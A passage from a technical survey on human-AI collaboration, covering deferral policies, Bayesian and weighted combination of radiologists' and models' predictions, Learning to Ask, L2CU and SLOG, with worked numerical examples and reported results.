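| 12 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No pneumonia |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pneumonia |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Pneumonia |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No pneumonia |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. Of the five X-rays to which the model gives a 0.6 probability of pneumonia, three show it, and of the fifteen to which it gives 0.2, three do. The same is true of the radiologist. Each alone is right on 15 of the 20. Averaging their probabilities gives the right answer on only 12, and so does following whichever party is more confident.

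The best rule for these X-rays is to answer "pneumonia" exactly when the two parties disagree, which is right every time. This rule is hard to guess, and each party's separate record, however long, would not reveal it. To find it, the hospital needs past cases that each include both parties' probabilities and the outcome. The theorem shows that averaging two good predictions is not a safe default, but it does not favour delegation over combination, because a learned deferral policy also needs joint records.

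The theorem's one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Even a probability of 0.95 is not enough, since the confident party may be wrong in just the cases where the two disagree. The paper suggests having one party normally decide and the other override only obvious mistakes.

### Averaging two numbers

With numerical answers there are values in between, so a combination has more room to improve on both parties. Suppose the model and the radiologist each estimate the width of a shadow without bias. Their errors have variances u and v and a correlation of ρ. If the model's estimate has weight w and hers has weight 1 − w, the variance of the weighted average is

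w²u + (1 − w)²v + 2w(1 − w)ρ√(uv)

This is smallest when w = (v − ρ√(uv)) / (u + v − 2ρ√(uv)), and its value is then

uv(1 − ρ²) / (u + v − 2ρ√(uv))

A deferral policy can do no better than the smaller of the two parties' variances. If the model's variance is 4 and the radiologist's is 9, deferral can't reduce the variance below 4.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Variance of the average | Variance under deferral |
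|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 0.78 | 3.56 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the model is more precise than the radiologist, some average with positive weights is more precise than the model alone whenever ρ is below √(u/v), which is 2/3 here. At exactly 2/3, the radiologist's estimate adds nothing. Above that, the best formula gives her estimate a negative weight, subtracting part of it to cancel the error they share. At a correlation of 0.8, this would lower the variance to 3.81, but a hospital would need to know the correlation quite accurately to benefit.

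If the errors are independent, deferral loses most when both parties are equally precise, because averaging their answers would halve the variance. It loses much less when one party is far more precise. With variances of 1 and 25, the best weighted average reduces the variance by only 4% compared with the better party alone.

A weighted average may still be much less accurate than the two parties' combined knowledge allows. In the simulation by Rastogi and colleagues, the target was the sum of ten independent features plus noise, each with a variance of 1. When the two models shared no features, each could add up only its own five, for a mean squared error of about 6. An equal average of the two predictions would reduce this to 3.5. Adding the predictions would reduce it to 1, because the sum includes all ten features and leaves only the noise. Rastogi and colleagues' framework excludes this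 option because it allows only weighted averages. These three error figures are calculated from the set-up, not taken from their measurements, but they show why it matters whether two predictions are combined as rival estimates or as separate pieces of evidence.

### What the deferral policy has to know

Even the best deferral accuracy is hard to reach, because the policy has to identify which party is better on each case. Nalisnick and colleagues asked how fine-grained its estimates of the expert's accuracy must be. In their analysis, the policy follows the usual deferral rule, and these estimates are calibrated over groups of cases, so the estimate for each group equals her average accuracy in it. The grouping also takes account of the model's output, so the model's confidence is the same for every case in a group. The policy therefore makes the same decision for all of them.

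They prove that, leaving ties aside, such a policy minimises the team's error if and only if no group mixes cases that should go to the expert with cases that should stay with the model.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of a group of X-rays and reports a confidence of 0.80. Half of the X-rays show patients who have had surgery. The radiologist is right on 95% of these and 70% of the others, so an estimate of 0.825 for her accuracy is perfectly calibrated for the group. Because this is higher than 0.80, every X-ray goes to her, and the team is right on 82.5% of them. A policy that distinguished the two halves would give the model the X-rays of patients who haven't had surgery, where it is right on 80%, and the team would be right on 87.5% overall. The five-point loss is the model's 10-point lead on that half multiplied by the half's share of the cases.

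The groups can be large if the expert's advantage follows a simple boundary such as past surgery. They must be smaller when her skill varies more from image to image, and Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a policy with such detailed knowledge of her may no longer need her. This is because a person who sees only the image cannot be right more often than the most probable label for that image. If the policy can predict that she will be right 95% of the time, some label has a probability of at least 0.95 given the image, and a good enough model could have learned it.

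They also recommend giving the policy the model's output as an input. Madras and colleagues did this, but most later systems do not. Without that input, the policy's own groups have to reproduce the model's distinctions as well as find the boundary between the two parties.

An expert can beat a perfect model of the images only if she knows something that is not in them. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) mentions a doctor who has the patient's medical records when the AI has only the chest X-ray. Pugnana and colleagues cite research on acute gastrointestinal bleeding, in which doctors deciding whether to admit a patient may consider the patient's use of anticoagulants, which a standard nine-variable risk score leaves out.

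The policy doesn't have access to this hidden information either, so it can at best average the expert's accuracy over everything she might know. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this generally leaves an error the policy cannot remove.

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the X-rays in a set and is right on 75% of them. Half the patients can describe their symptoms, and the radiologist is right about 95% of these. The other half are unconscious, and she is right about 65%. Her average of 80% is higher than the model's, so the best policy sends her every X-ray, and the team is right 80% of the time. If the policy's input included whether each patient was conscious, it could leave the unconscious patients to the model, and the team would be right 85% of the time. More training data would not help, because the policy's input would still be the same for both kinds of patient.

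The excess error disappears only if, for every image, the hidden information never changes which party is better. Here, the hospital could solve the problem by recording whether each patient is conscious, which would turn a hidden fact into an ordinary feature. It could hardly do this for everything a doctor notices during a conversation.

Hidden information is thus a hospital's best reason to involve the radiologist, but it also makes the choice of when to involve her less reliable. Nalisnick and colleagues consider combining answers the more natural approach when the parties see very different things. Bayesian combination, for instance, uses the radiologist's answer to update the model's probabilities, so anything she knows can influence the result through her answer. The hospital then has to pay for her answer on every case where it wants to combine the two.

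### Learning to Ask

Pugnana and colleagues designed *Learning to Ask* to collect the expert's input on only some cases and still combine it with the model's evidence. The system has three parts:

- A standard model f(x), which predicts from the case alone.
- An enriched model g(x, h), which predicts from the case and the expert's feedback h.
- A selection rule s(x), which decides whether to ask the expert before anyone has seen her feedback.

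The feedback h can be a diagnosis, a probability, the result of an extra test or a written report. Learning to defer is the special case in which h is the expert's label and the enriched model repeats it. Wilder and colleagues had already used the expert's answer as an input to a prediction, but their system accepted only a label and had no fixed limit on how often it could query the expert.

Suppose the hospital can ask about at most a share β of its X-rays. For any given pair of models, the best rule is to ask when

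(expected loss of f on x) − (expected loss of g on x) > τ

where τ is the smallest threshold, at or above 0, that keeps the share of questions within β. This is Okati and colleagues' triage theorem with the enriched model in place of the human.

The rule compares the model alone with the model plus the expert, so the expert's own accuracy matters only indirectly. In the four-diagnosis example, asking the expert about a share β of the patients gives an accuracy of 1/2 + β/2. Asking about half of them gives 75%, the same as the oracle that always picks the right party. Deferring the same patients to the same expert would leave accuracy at 50%.

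There are two ways to train the system. In *sequential training*, the designer first trains the enriched model on cases with feedback, then treats it as the "expert" in an ordinary learning-to-defer problem. The designer can then use an existing deferral loss to train the standard model and the selection rule together, and the loss's guarantees still hold.

*Joint training* fits all three parts at once. Let w, between 0 and 1, be how strongly the selection rule favours asking. The loss on one case is

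(1 − w) · (1 − f's probability for the correct label) + w · (1 − g's probability for the correct label)

If f gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.6, g gives it 0.9, and w, the weight on g, is 0.7, the loss is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. Training can reduce the loss by improving either model, or by raising w, since g does better on this case. Pugnana and colleagues first trained the two models separately before joining them, because joint training from the start could end up training only one of them.

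The joint loss provably has realizable consistency but not ordinary consistency, so it has no guarantee in the more usual case where some errors are unavoidable.

### Tests with simulated experts

The first test had four labels and four informative features. A decision tree that used two of the features stood in for the expert, and a small neural network used the other two. Both versions of Learning to Ask were much more accurate than learning to defer when the standard model answered fewer than half the cases. Joint training was more accurate than learning to defer at every level of coverage, but sequential training was less accurate once coverage reached 70%.

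Pugnana and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. The enriched model was about 20% more accurate than the simulated expert, so the second stage of sequential training relied on it too heavily and neglected the standard model. Adding a penalty for each question during training reduced the problem. In a later test on X-rays, a penalty of 0.2 improved the sequential version's accuracy by about 16% at 90% coverage. The guarantee that the best combination is never worse did not extend to a system that had to learn the combination from limited data.

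The X-ray test used about 4,400 images, each read by at least three physicians for four conditions: a nodule or mass, airspace opacity, a collapsed lung and a fracture. The system had to decide only whether the patient was healthy, meaning free of all four. Pugnana and colleagues simulated an expert who reported each condition with a probability equal to the share of physicians who had reported it. If the simulated expert reported no condition, its answer was "healthy".

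When the feedback was this single answer, Learning to Ask did no better than learning to defer, and every method did barely better than the expert alone. The two-label argument predicts this. The decision is between "healthy" and "not healthy", and the expert's answer is one of the same two labels, so the enriched model can do little except follow or ignore it.

In the other version, the feedback was the four shares themselves, such as 2/3 for opacity and 0 for a fracture. Both versions of Learning to Ask now outperformed learning to defer, by up to about 5%. With four shares instead of a single word, an enriched model can treat a unanimous report differently from a split one.

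That gain occurred at 10% coverage, where people must give input on about 90% of the images. The team surpassed both the expert and the model alone only at 5% coverage or less, when people had to review at least 95% of the images. The two methods also received different amounts of human input. Each set of shares pools the opinions of at least three physicians, whereas learning to defer received one simulated answer per image. For 1,000 X-rays at 10% coverage, the shares would take at least 2,700 readings and the single answers 900. A fairer comparison would have learning to defer use a majority vote of the same physicians.

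The simulation may also have made the single expert less reliable than a real one. Suppose one of three physicians reports both an opacity and a nodule, and the other two report nothing. A physician picked at random would report "healthy" with probability 2/3, but the simulated expert, which draws each condition separately, does so with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works when one radiologist states her own probabilities, which people often misjudge.

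Asking also takes human time, which the accuracy figures do not measure. An expert probably needs longer to give four probabilities than a single verdict, and under this design she makes none of the final decisions. Asking takes less time if the missing information is a plain fact. For example, a nurse can find out whether a patient takes anticoagulants, and the enriched model can use the answer without anyone reading an X-ray.

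Pugnana and colleagues' system always asks the same question, and they leave open how it might learn which question to ask. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies the related choice of what information to give the expert, rather than what to ask her. The system picks an expert and a source of information for that expert before seeing what the source contains. A source is worth buying only if it is expected to reduce the expert's loss by more than its fee.

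Suppose one radiologist has an error rate of 0.20, which earlier scans would reduce to 0.12, and a second has an error rate of 0.16 that the scans would not change. If using the scans adds a penalty of 0.03 to the error rate, the first radiologist becomes the better choice, with a total of 0.15 against 0.16. A penalty of 0.05 would raise that total to 0.17, so the second radiologist would remain the better choice.

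Such a system can learn to make the wrong choice if it is trained by multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of source. In one of the paper's examples, the first expert has a total cost of 0.10 without an extra source and 0.90 with it, and the second has a total cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the source, but the multiplied loss favours the second expert because the first expert's unused option has such a high total cost. The paper's proposed method avoids this by directly estimating each expert's error with each source and then adding the fees.

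At every fee tested, this method had a lower average loss on fact-checking and fraud detection than a deferral system that could not buy information. But all the experts were models, which can answer the same case again with each new source without being affected by their earlier answers. A radiologist who has already read an X-ray without the earlier scans may be influenced by her first reading when she reads it again with them.

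## Combining the human's and the model's answers by formula

A hospital that asks both a radiologist and a model about an X-ray has to combine their answers into one. Averaging works only if both give numbers, and a radiologist usually gives just a label. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, showed how to combine a label with a model's probabilities using Bayes' rule and a record of the expert's past mistakes.

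### Bayes' rule with a confusion matrix

The record is a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the expert gives each answer for each true label. Let m(j) be the model's probability for label j, and let φ(i, j) be how often the expert answers i when the correct label is j. If she answers i, the combined probability of label j is

φ(i, j) · m(j) / [sum of φ(i, k) · m(k) over all labels k]

Suppose the model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.80 for pneumonia. The radiologist is right 85% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. She also says "pneumonia". The two products are 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 for pneumonia and 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 for no pneumonia, so the combined probability of pneumonia is 0.68/0.71, or about 0.96. If she had said "no pneumonia", the products would have been 0.12 and 0.17. The combined probability of pneumonia would then be about 0.41, and the team's answer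 would be "no pneumonia".

The matrix separates the radiologist's two kinds of error, which her overall accuracy combines. Suppose a second radiologist detects 70% of pneumonias and raises a false alarm for only 5% of other patients. When she says "pneumonia", the odds of pneumonia rise by a factor of 0.70/0.05 = 14, enough to raise a model's probability of 0.30 to 0.86. When she says "no pneumonia", the odds fall to about a third of their previous value (0.30/0.95), so a model's probability of 0.80 drops to 0.56 and the team still answers "pneumonia".

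The formula needs calibrated model probabilities. Neural networks are often overconfident, so Kerrigan and colleagues first apply *temperature scaling*, which uses a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The formula also assumes that the human and the model err independently given the true label. Among patients who have pneumonia, for example, the model's output must not help predict what the radiologist will say. Kerrigan and colleagues thought this assumption was unlikely to hold exactly, but found the dependence relatively weak in their data.

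With 16 labels, the matrix has 256 entries, too many to estimate by counting from a few cases. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore start from a prior guess that the human is about as accurate as the classifier was on its training images, and adjust it as data come in. Ten images with known labels were then enough for the combination to beat both the human and the classifier. Ten images are too few to learn much about anyone's pattern of mistakes, so the matrix is still mostly the prior guess. The method should therefore work less well for an expert whose pattern of mistakes is unusual.

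### Tests on photographs

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the formula on crowd workers' labels for two sets of photographs. CIFAR-10H covers 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and ImageNet-16H has photographs in 16 classes, distorted with varying amounts of noise. For each photograph, they picked one worker's label at random.

| | Model's errors | Human's errors | Combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
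| CIFAR-10H | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

In both cases, the combination made about a third fewer errors than the human alone, even though the model was less accurate than the human. For one photograph of a bear, the worker answered "dog" and the model gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78. The combined answer was still "bear", but its probability fell to 0.74 and that of "dog" rose above the model's estimate.

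The model's probabilities were essential to this. When Kerrigan and colleagues kept only its top label, the combination failed on CIFAR-10H, and on ImageNet-16H it needed many labelled images to work. They also proved that a team's accuracy depends on how confident the model is, as well as on how often it is right. If the radiologist with 85% accuracy misreads an X-ray, the team gets the right answer only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.85. Two models that give it 0.80 and 0.90 are equally accurate on that X-ray, but only the second corrects her. A very overconfident model always overrules the human, so the team's error rate approaches the model's, while with a very underconfident model it approaches the human's.

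Both tests used image classification, and the researchers combined the answers afterward, so nobody had to work with the combined result or accept being overruled by it.

### One piece of evidence counted twice

The 0.96 in the first example is correct only if the radiologist's answer adds information to the model's. Suppose the model gives 0.80 to X-rays that show a certain shadow, and she says "pneumonia" whenever she sees the same shadow. Her answer adds nothing, so 80 out of 100 such patients have the disease, but the formula gives 0.96 because it counts the shadow twice.

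In this example the formula gets only the confidence wrong, not the answer, but with a rare disease the error could also change the treatment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After one flag the chance of disease is only 6.5%, but after two independent flags it is 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment. If both flags came from the same blood test, however, the chance would still be 6.5% after the second. A hospital that relied on the formula would then treat about 14 healthy patients for every sick one.

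A better model can make double counting worse. Nalisnick and colleagues consider a model that already gives the true probability for every image, paired with a human who sees only the image. Her answer adds no information, but the formula still shifts the probability towards it, and they proved that the result is miscalibrated whenever her answers are at all related to the correct label. A second model trained on the human's and the first model's past answers, much like the enriched model in Learning to Ask, can learn to ignore her answers when they are redundant. The formula cannot, because its confusion matrix records only how her answers relate to the correct label.

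They predicted that improving a model's calibration would improve the team when the human and the model use different information, but not when they share it. They tested this on ImageNet-16H, where both receive the same photograph, by using temperature scaling to vary a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. The best-calibrated version never produced the best team results, whether measured by accuracy, calibration or the probability given to the correct label. This is compatible with Kerrigan and colleagues' finding that calibration helps, since extreme over- or underconfidence can still be worse than good calibration.

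The second test used the skin-lesion images of HAM10000 and simulated experts. When the expert had only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, and the classifier had only the image, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best team on all three measures. Another expert was a noisy copy of the classifier, and that team was most accurate with the worst-calibrated version. This is likely because an overconfident classifier overrules the expert, which is the right thing to do when the expert is a noisy copy. With an expert that had both the image and the patient details, the third-best-calibrated classifier gave the best team.

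Nalisnick and colleagues then corrupted the simulated experts' answers in seven ways, either adding errors or making the experts over-report one diagnosis. The predicted pattern held in 55 of 56 comparisons. The formula therefore seems safest for a person who knows things the model doesn't and least safe for one who looks at the same image, and a radiologist does both.

### What a single label leaves out

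Nalisnick and colleagues also asked whether the combined probabilities stay calibrated if the human and the model are each calibrated over their own way of grouping the cases. If the independence assumption holds, the combination stays calibrated over the model's groups, because the formula uses the model's probabilities in full. In general, it does not stay calibrated over the human's groups.

Suppose a radiologist privately distinguishes two equally common kinds of patient, one with a 90% chance of pneumonia and one with a 60% chance, and says "pneumonia" for both. If the model can't tell them apart, the best any formula can do is give every patient a 75% chance, which is too low for the first kind and too high for the second. The confusion matrix doesn't help, since it averages over all patients with the same true label.

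In a simulation with the best possible combination of the model's probabilities and a single human label, the calibration error was 0 over the model's groups. It was 0.09 over the human's groups when the two parties' information overlapped and 0.144 when it was independent. These figures measure how much of the human's knowledge is lost when she gives only a label, not whether combining is worthwhile. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting several answers per case, which would gradually reveal the probabilities behind them but multiplies the human work. They also suggest the alternative of calibrating the model over the human's groups as well as its own, which requires knowing what her groups are.

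### A person or a second model

A hospital that wants a second opinion on the model's answer could also get it from another model. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked when a person paired with a model does better than both a pair of people and a pair of models. They call this complementarity, though the usual test for complementarity is different.

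They used 4,800 images from ImageNet-16H at four levels of noise. The data contain 28,997 answers, about six per image, from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The models were several standard image classifiers that the researchers had tuned to the noise to varying degrees. Their method gives the human and the model each a hidden score for every label and estimates how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated, rather than assuming independence.

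At the lowest noise level, the correlation was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers, and only about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. Some images fooled nearly all the people but few of the classifiers, and others did the reverse. A person and a classifier together therefore bring more independent evidence to each image than two people or two classifiers do.

Their formula shows how much this is worth. Let a and b be the strengths of the two parties' signals, meaning how far the correct label's score stands out from the noise, and let ρ be the correlation. The strength of the pair is

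√[(a² + b² − 2abρ) / (1 − ρ²)]

If both parties have a strength of 1, the pair has a strength of 1.20 at a correlation of 0.4 and 1.08 at a correlation of 0.7. A mixed pair, made up of a person and a classifier, loses the advantage of its lower correlation if one member is too weak. For their predictions, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two classifiers. With these values, the mixed pair beats two people if the classifier's signal is more than about 79% as strong as the person's. It beats two classifiers if the person's signal is more than about 72% as strong as the classifier's.

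Pairing AlexNet, one of the weaker classifiers, with a person did not always beat pairing two people, which is an example of the first limit. The second limit probably matters more now, because image models have improved a great deal since 2022 and people have not. On tasks like this one, pairing a model with another model may often work better than pairing it with a person. If a person has information that no model has, their answers would still be much less correlated with the models' answers, and the limits would be different.

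### The cost of ignoring overlap

People also combine evidence as if it were independent when it is not, which is called *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues worked out how much harm this does when a person and an AI estimate the same quantity. They describe each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Both draw on a common pool of small clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

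Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the person's and τ_A the AI's, and let T be the sum of all three. A person who weights every source by its precision, and ignores the overlap, has an expected squared error of

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is what the error would be if the sources were independent, and the second is the extra error from their overlap. Amin and colleagues wrote this formula for a person, but a computer that weights the estimates the same way has the same error. The table uses λ = 0.6 and τ₀ = τ_H = 1.

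| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Both, ignoring overlap | Both, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes the person slightly less accurate, because its few new clues do not make up for the double counting. The medium AI helps. The strong AI is more accurate alone than with a person who ignores the overlap. The best combination has the lowest error in every row, so the losses come entirely from how the person combines the estimates.

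More generally, if less than half of the AI's information is redundant, the AI always helps the person. Above one half, it helps only once it reaches a certain precision. Above a second threshold (0.75 in this example), the pair never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as models improve, provided the models keep drawing on the same sources, and they recommend training AI to predict what people miss. Amin and colleagues present only theoretical results and leave measuring the overlap in fields such as medicine to later work.

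### The no-free-lunch theorem

To allow for overlap, a hospital has to know how the two parties' answers are related. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that, without this knowledge, a fixed strategy for yes-or-no questions is guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate party only if it essentially always follows the same party.

More exactly, the strategy must follow that party whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If that party's probability is exactly one half, the strategy must give the same answer whatever the others' probabilities are.

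The proof builds a set of cases on which any other strategy fails. Suppose a strategy sides with the radiologist and answers "no pneumonia" when the model gives 0.6 and she gives 0.4. Consider these 19 X-rays.

| Number of X-rays | Model's probability of pneumonia | Radiologist's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Pneumonia |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | No pneumonia |
| 9 | 0 | 0.4 | No pneumonia |

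Both parties are calibrated. The model is right on 15 X-rays and the radiologist on 13. The strategy gets the first six wrong, so it is right on at most 13, which is worse than the model and no better than the radiologist. If the strategy also ever rejects the radiologist's answer, a similar set exists on which it is worse than her and no better than the model. When a hospital receives both sets in equal proportion, the strategy is worse than both the model and the radiologist.

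Bayes' rule can also fail if its independence assumption is false. In the earlier example of 20 X-rays, on which each party was right 15 times, pneumonia was present exactly when the two disagreed. Treating their probabilities as independent gives pneumonia a probability of 0.84 in the patients to whom both parties give 0.6, none of whom has it, and 0.47 in the patients on whom they disagree, all of whom have it. The rule is right on 12 of the 20, the same as a plain average.

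The theorem leaves several possibilities open besides following a party who is completely certain. If the parties are independent given the truth, their separate records are enough to combine their answers, which is how juries and some machine-learning methods benefit from many opinions. The paper argues that nobody can guarantee this independence for a person and a model. The theorem also concerns only the number of wrong answers. If a hospital scores probabilities by squared error, the average of the two parties' probabilities never scores worse than the less accurate party's. The question is still open for three or more labels, as in Kerrigan and colleagues' experiments.

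### Using an AI of unknown quality

A forecaster with a new AI system often has no record of how well it predicts outcomes, but she can easily compare its forecasts with her own. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when she can be sure of benefiting from the AI in this situation.

A forecaster can take the part of an AI's forecast that her own forecast does not predict, and add a small multiple of it to her own. Even if she does not know exactly how good the AI is, this provably lowers her expected squared error, provided that the AI's forecasts are related to the truth by at least some known minimum amount and its errors are not positively correlated with hers.

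If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee exists only when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in her forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If a fifth of the variation in her forecasts is noise and δ is 0.5, then γ has to be below 0.1. If only a twentieth is noise, the limit falls to 0.025. A good forecaster therefore has little room to use an AI that shares her mistakes. Byun and Wilder see this as a shift from complementing people towards replacing them, since the AI earns its place mainly where the person is weak.

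They measured these correlations on two collections of forecasts, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on 43 social-science survey experiments, where people and models had predicted effect sizes. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, because an outcome that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction.

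Byun and Wilder then tried prompts that told the model to correct for human errors, argue against the obvious view or rely on different information. The correlation became negative for only one prompt on one dataset, when the model had to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments. It fell to −0.338, and the combined squared error was 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the best forecast from the human data alone. This prompt made the model's forecasts slightly more useful in combination, even though it raised the model's own error from 0.0285 to 0.0351.

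### One party or both, case by case

In principle the best combination is never worse than the human alone, but a learned combination can be worse. A system might therefore choose for each case whether to use the model alone, the human alone, or both together. Learning to complement and defer to multiple users (LECODU) decides when to combine answers, when to defer, and how many people to involve. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026) compared it with six learning-to-defer systems in *L2CU*. LECODU reached 98.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10H, while the best of the six reached 97.6%. The comparison does not show how many human answers each system used, so part of the lead may come from extra human work.

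L2CU makes the choice once for each person instead of once for each case. It is designed for people it has not seen in training, whose confusion matrices are therefore unknown, and it works as follows:

1. Group past annotators by the kinds of mistakes they make.
2. Train a separate model for each group, which takes both the image and a person's label and gives the final answer.
3. Ask a new person to label a small set of images with known answers, 200 of them for CIFAR-10, and match that person to a group.
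4. Accept the person only if the image classifier is more accurate than they are on this set. From then on, the system combines their label with the image in every case.

| | Accepted people alone | With L2CU |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 83.6% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10H | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST-H (clothing) | 66.2% | 87.8% |
| Chaoyang (pathology) | 85.8% | 98.8% |

Matching people to the right group affects accuracy. In a simulation, some people confused planes with birds, some horses with deer and some trucks with cars. Using a single model for everyone lowered average accuracy from 88.0% to 83.5%, while using a separate model for each group raised it to 96.8%. It may also be better to leave some cases to the human alone. In the pathology data, one of the three experts was right 99.6% of the time, and combining that expert's labels with the model lowered accuracy to 99.3%.

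These tests were probably too easy. Pitawela and colleagues estimated each test person's confusion matrix from real answers, then used it to draw random labels for the test images. The simulated errors depend only on the true class, so within each class they are independent of the model's errors. Real people tend to mislabel the same blurred or unusual images that a model mislabels, and the simulation leaves out this tendency.

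L2CU was sometimes right when both the person and the classifier were wrong. This can happen whenever there are at least three labels. Suppose a classifier gives an image 0.45 for "shirt", 0.40 for "coat" and 0.15 for "pullover", and the person says "pullover". If this person says "pullover" for 5% of shirts, 30% of coats and 50% of pullovers, multiplying the classifier's probabilities by these rates gives 0.02, 0.12 and 0.08. The combined answer is "coat", which neither the person nor the classifier chose.

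Such cases made up 0.05% of the answers on CIFAR-10H, 0.13% on the pathology images and 4.29% on the clothing images. The last figure is doubtful because the breakdown it comes from implies that people were right on about 89% of the clothing images, while the main results give 66%. The two sets of results agree for CIFAR-10H, where the classifier alone was right on about 97.1% of the images and L2CU on 99.3%. Almost all of that gain therefore came from images on which the person or the classifier already had the right answer. An oracle that picked the right answer whenever either of them had it would have reached 99.8%.

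## Machine guidance for a human who decides every case

Under *learning to guide*, the machine gives the radiologist information about the X-ray and she then makes every decision herself, whereas a formula that merges their two answers can overrule her. Banerjee and colleagues require that she can understand the guidance and that it helps with the decision she has to make. A short written report on the image can easily be understandable. Making it helpful is harder, because a model trained to imitate radiologists' reports may match their usual wording and still leave out the finding she needs to decide correctly.

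### How SLOG trains a model to write guidance

Their training method, SLOG, starts with a *vision-language model*, which takes an image and produces text, and which has already learned to write radiology findings. Ideally, a doctor would make a decision with each new version of the text, and training would adjust the model according to how well she did. But training needs far more decisions than a doctor could make, and gradient descent cannot work through a person's judgement. SLOG therefore uses a *surrogate model*, a second network that predicts how good the doctor's decisions would be. (This is different from a surrogate loss.) The method works as follows:

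1. Collect decisions that people made with the help of the model's text, and rate each one from 0 to 1, for example by comparing it with the correct label.
2. Train the surrogate to predict these ratings from the image and the text.
3. Freeze the surrogate, let the vision-language model write guidance for a batch of new images, and adjust that model to lower the loss below.
4. Repeat with another batch.

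The loss is

(error in reproducing radiologists' reports) − λ · (average predicted quality of the decisions)

The first term keeps the model from drifting towards text that the surrogate scores highly but that has little to do with the image. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Suppose one version of the model has a reproduction error of 2.0, and the surrogate predicts a quality of 0.9 for decisions about pneumonia and 0.5 for decisions about fractures, an average of 0.7. With λ at 1, the loss is 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3. A second version has a reproduction error of 2.1 but a predicted quality of 0.9 for both decisions, so its loss is 1.2. Because training lowers the loss, it moves the model towards the second version, although that version imitates radiologists slightly less well.

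The new images in step 3 need no labels, so only the ratings are expensive. The workshop paper *Learning to Guide* used ratings of how informative the text was. Rating the decisions is closer to the goal, since a doctor can find a text informative and still decide wrongly.

### Results with a simulated doctor and a real one

Banerjee and colleagues tested SLOG on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 377,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The task was to assign 14 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture or "no finding". A trained network took the place of the human and received the image and the guidance. Its training labels came from software that extracted diagnoses from the radiologists' written impressions.

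They measured the results by *F1*, which combines precision P (the share of reported findings that are present) and recall R (the share of present findings that are reported) as 2PR/(P + R). *Micro F1* pools all the labels, so common findings count most, while *macro F1* averages the scores of the separate labels. The table gives micro F1 for three vision-language models, in per cent.

| Model writing the guidance | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SLOG |
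|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 32.19 | 32.55 | 33.91 |
| R2GenCMN | 29.53 | 31.34 | 32.04 |
| R2GenMamba | 29.71 | 30.97 | 32.90 |

SLOG beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points, but all the scores are low. With R2Gen and SLOG, about two thirds of the reported findings were wrong and about two thirds of the real ones were missing. Recall for pneumonia was 0.65%. This guidance is too poor for hospital use, and SLOG can't improve it much because its results depend on the model it starts from. LLaVA, a general-purpose model, had a micro F1 of only 13.66% before fine-tuning, so Banerjee and colleagues did not apply SLOG to it.

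SLOG did much better on a simpler task with computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. The decisions were six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained two rubber cylinders or a small red metal cube. A program answered them from the text alone. Micro F1 rose from 95.05% with ordinary fine-tuning to 97.12% with SLOG.

The main X-ray experiments used ratings for 10% of the training data, or about 12,500 reports. Rating that many would be a lot of work for real doctors. With R2GenCMN, however, rating only 1% of the data lowered micro F1 just slightly, from 32.04% to 31.89%, still higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

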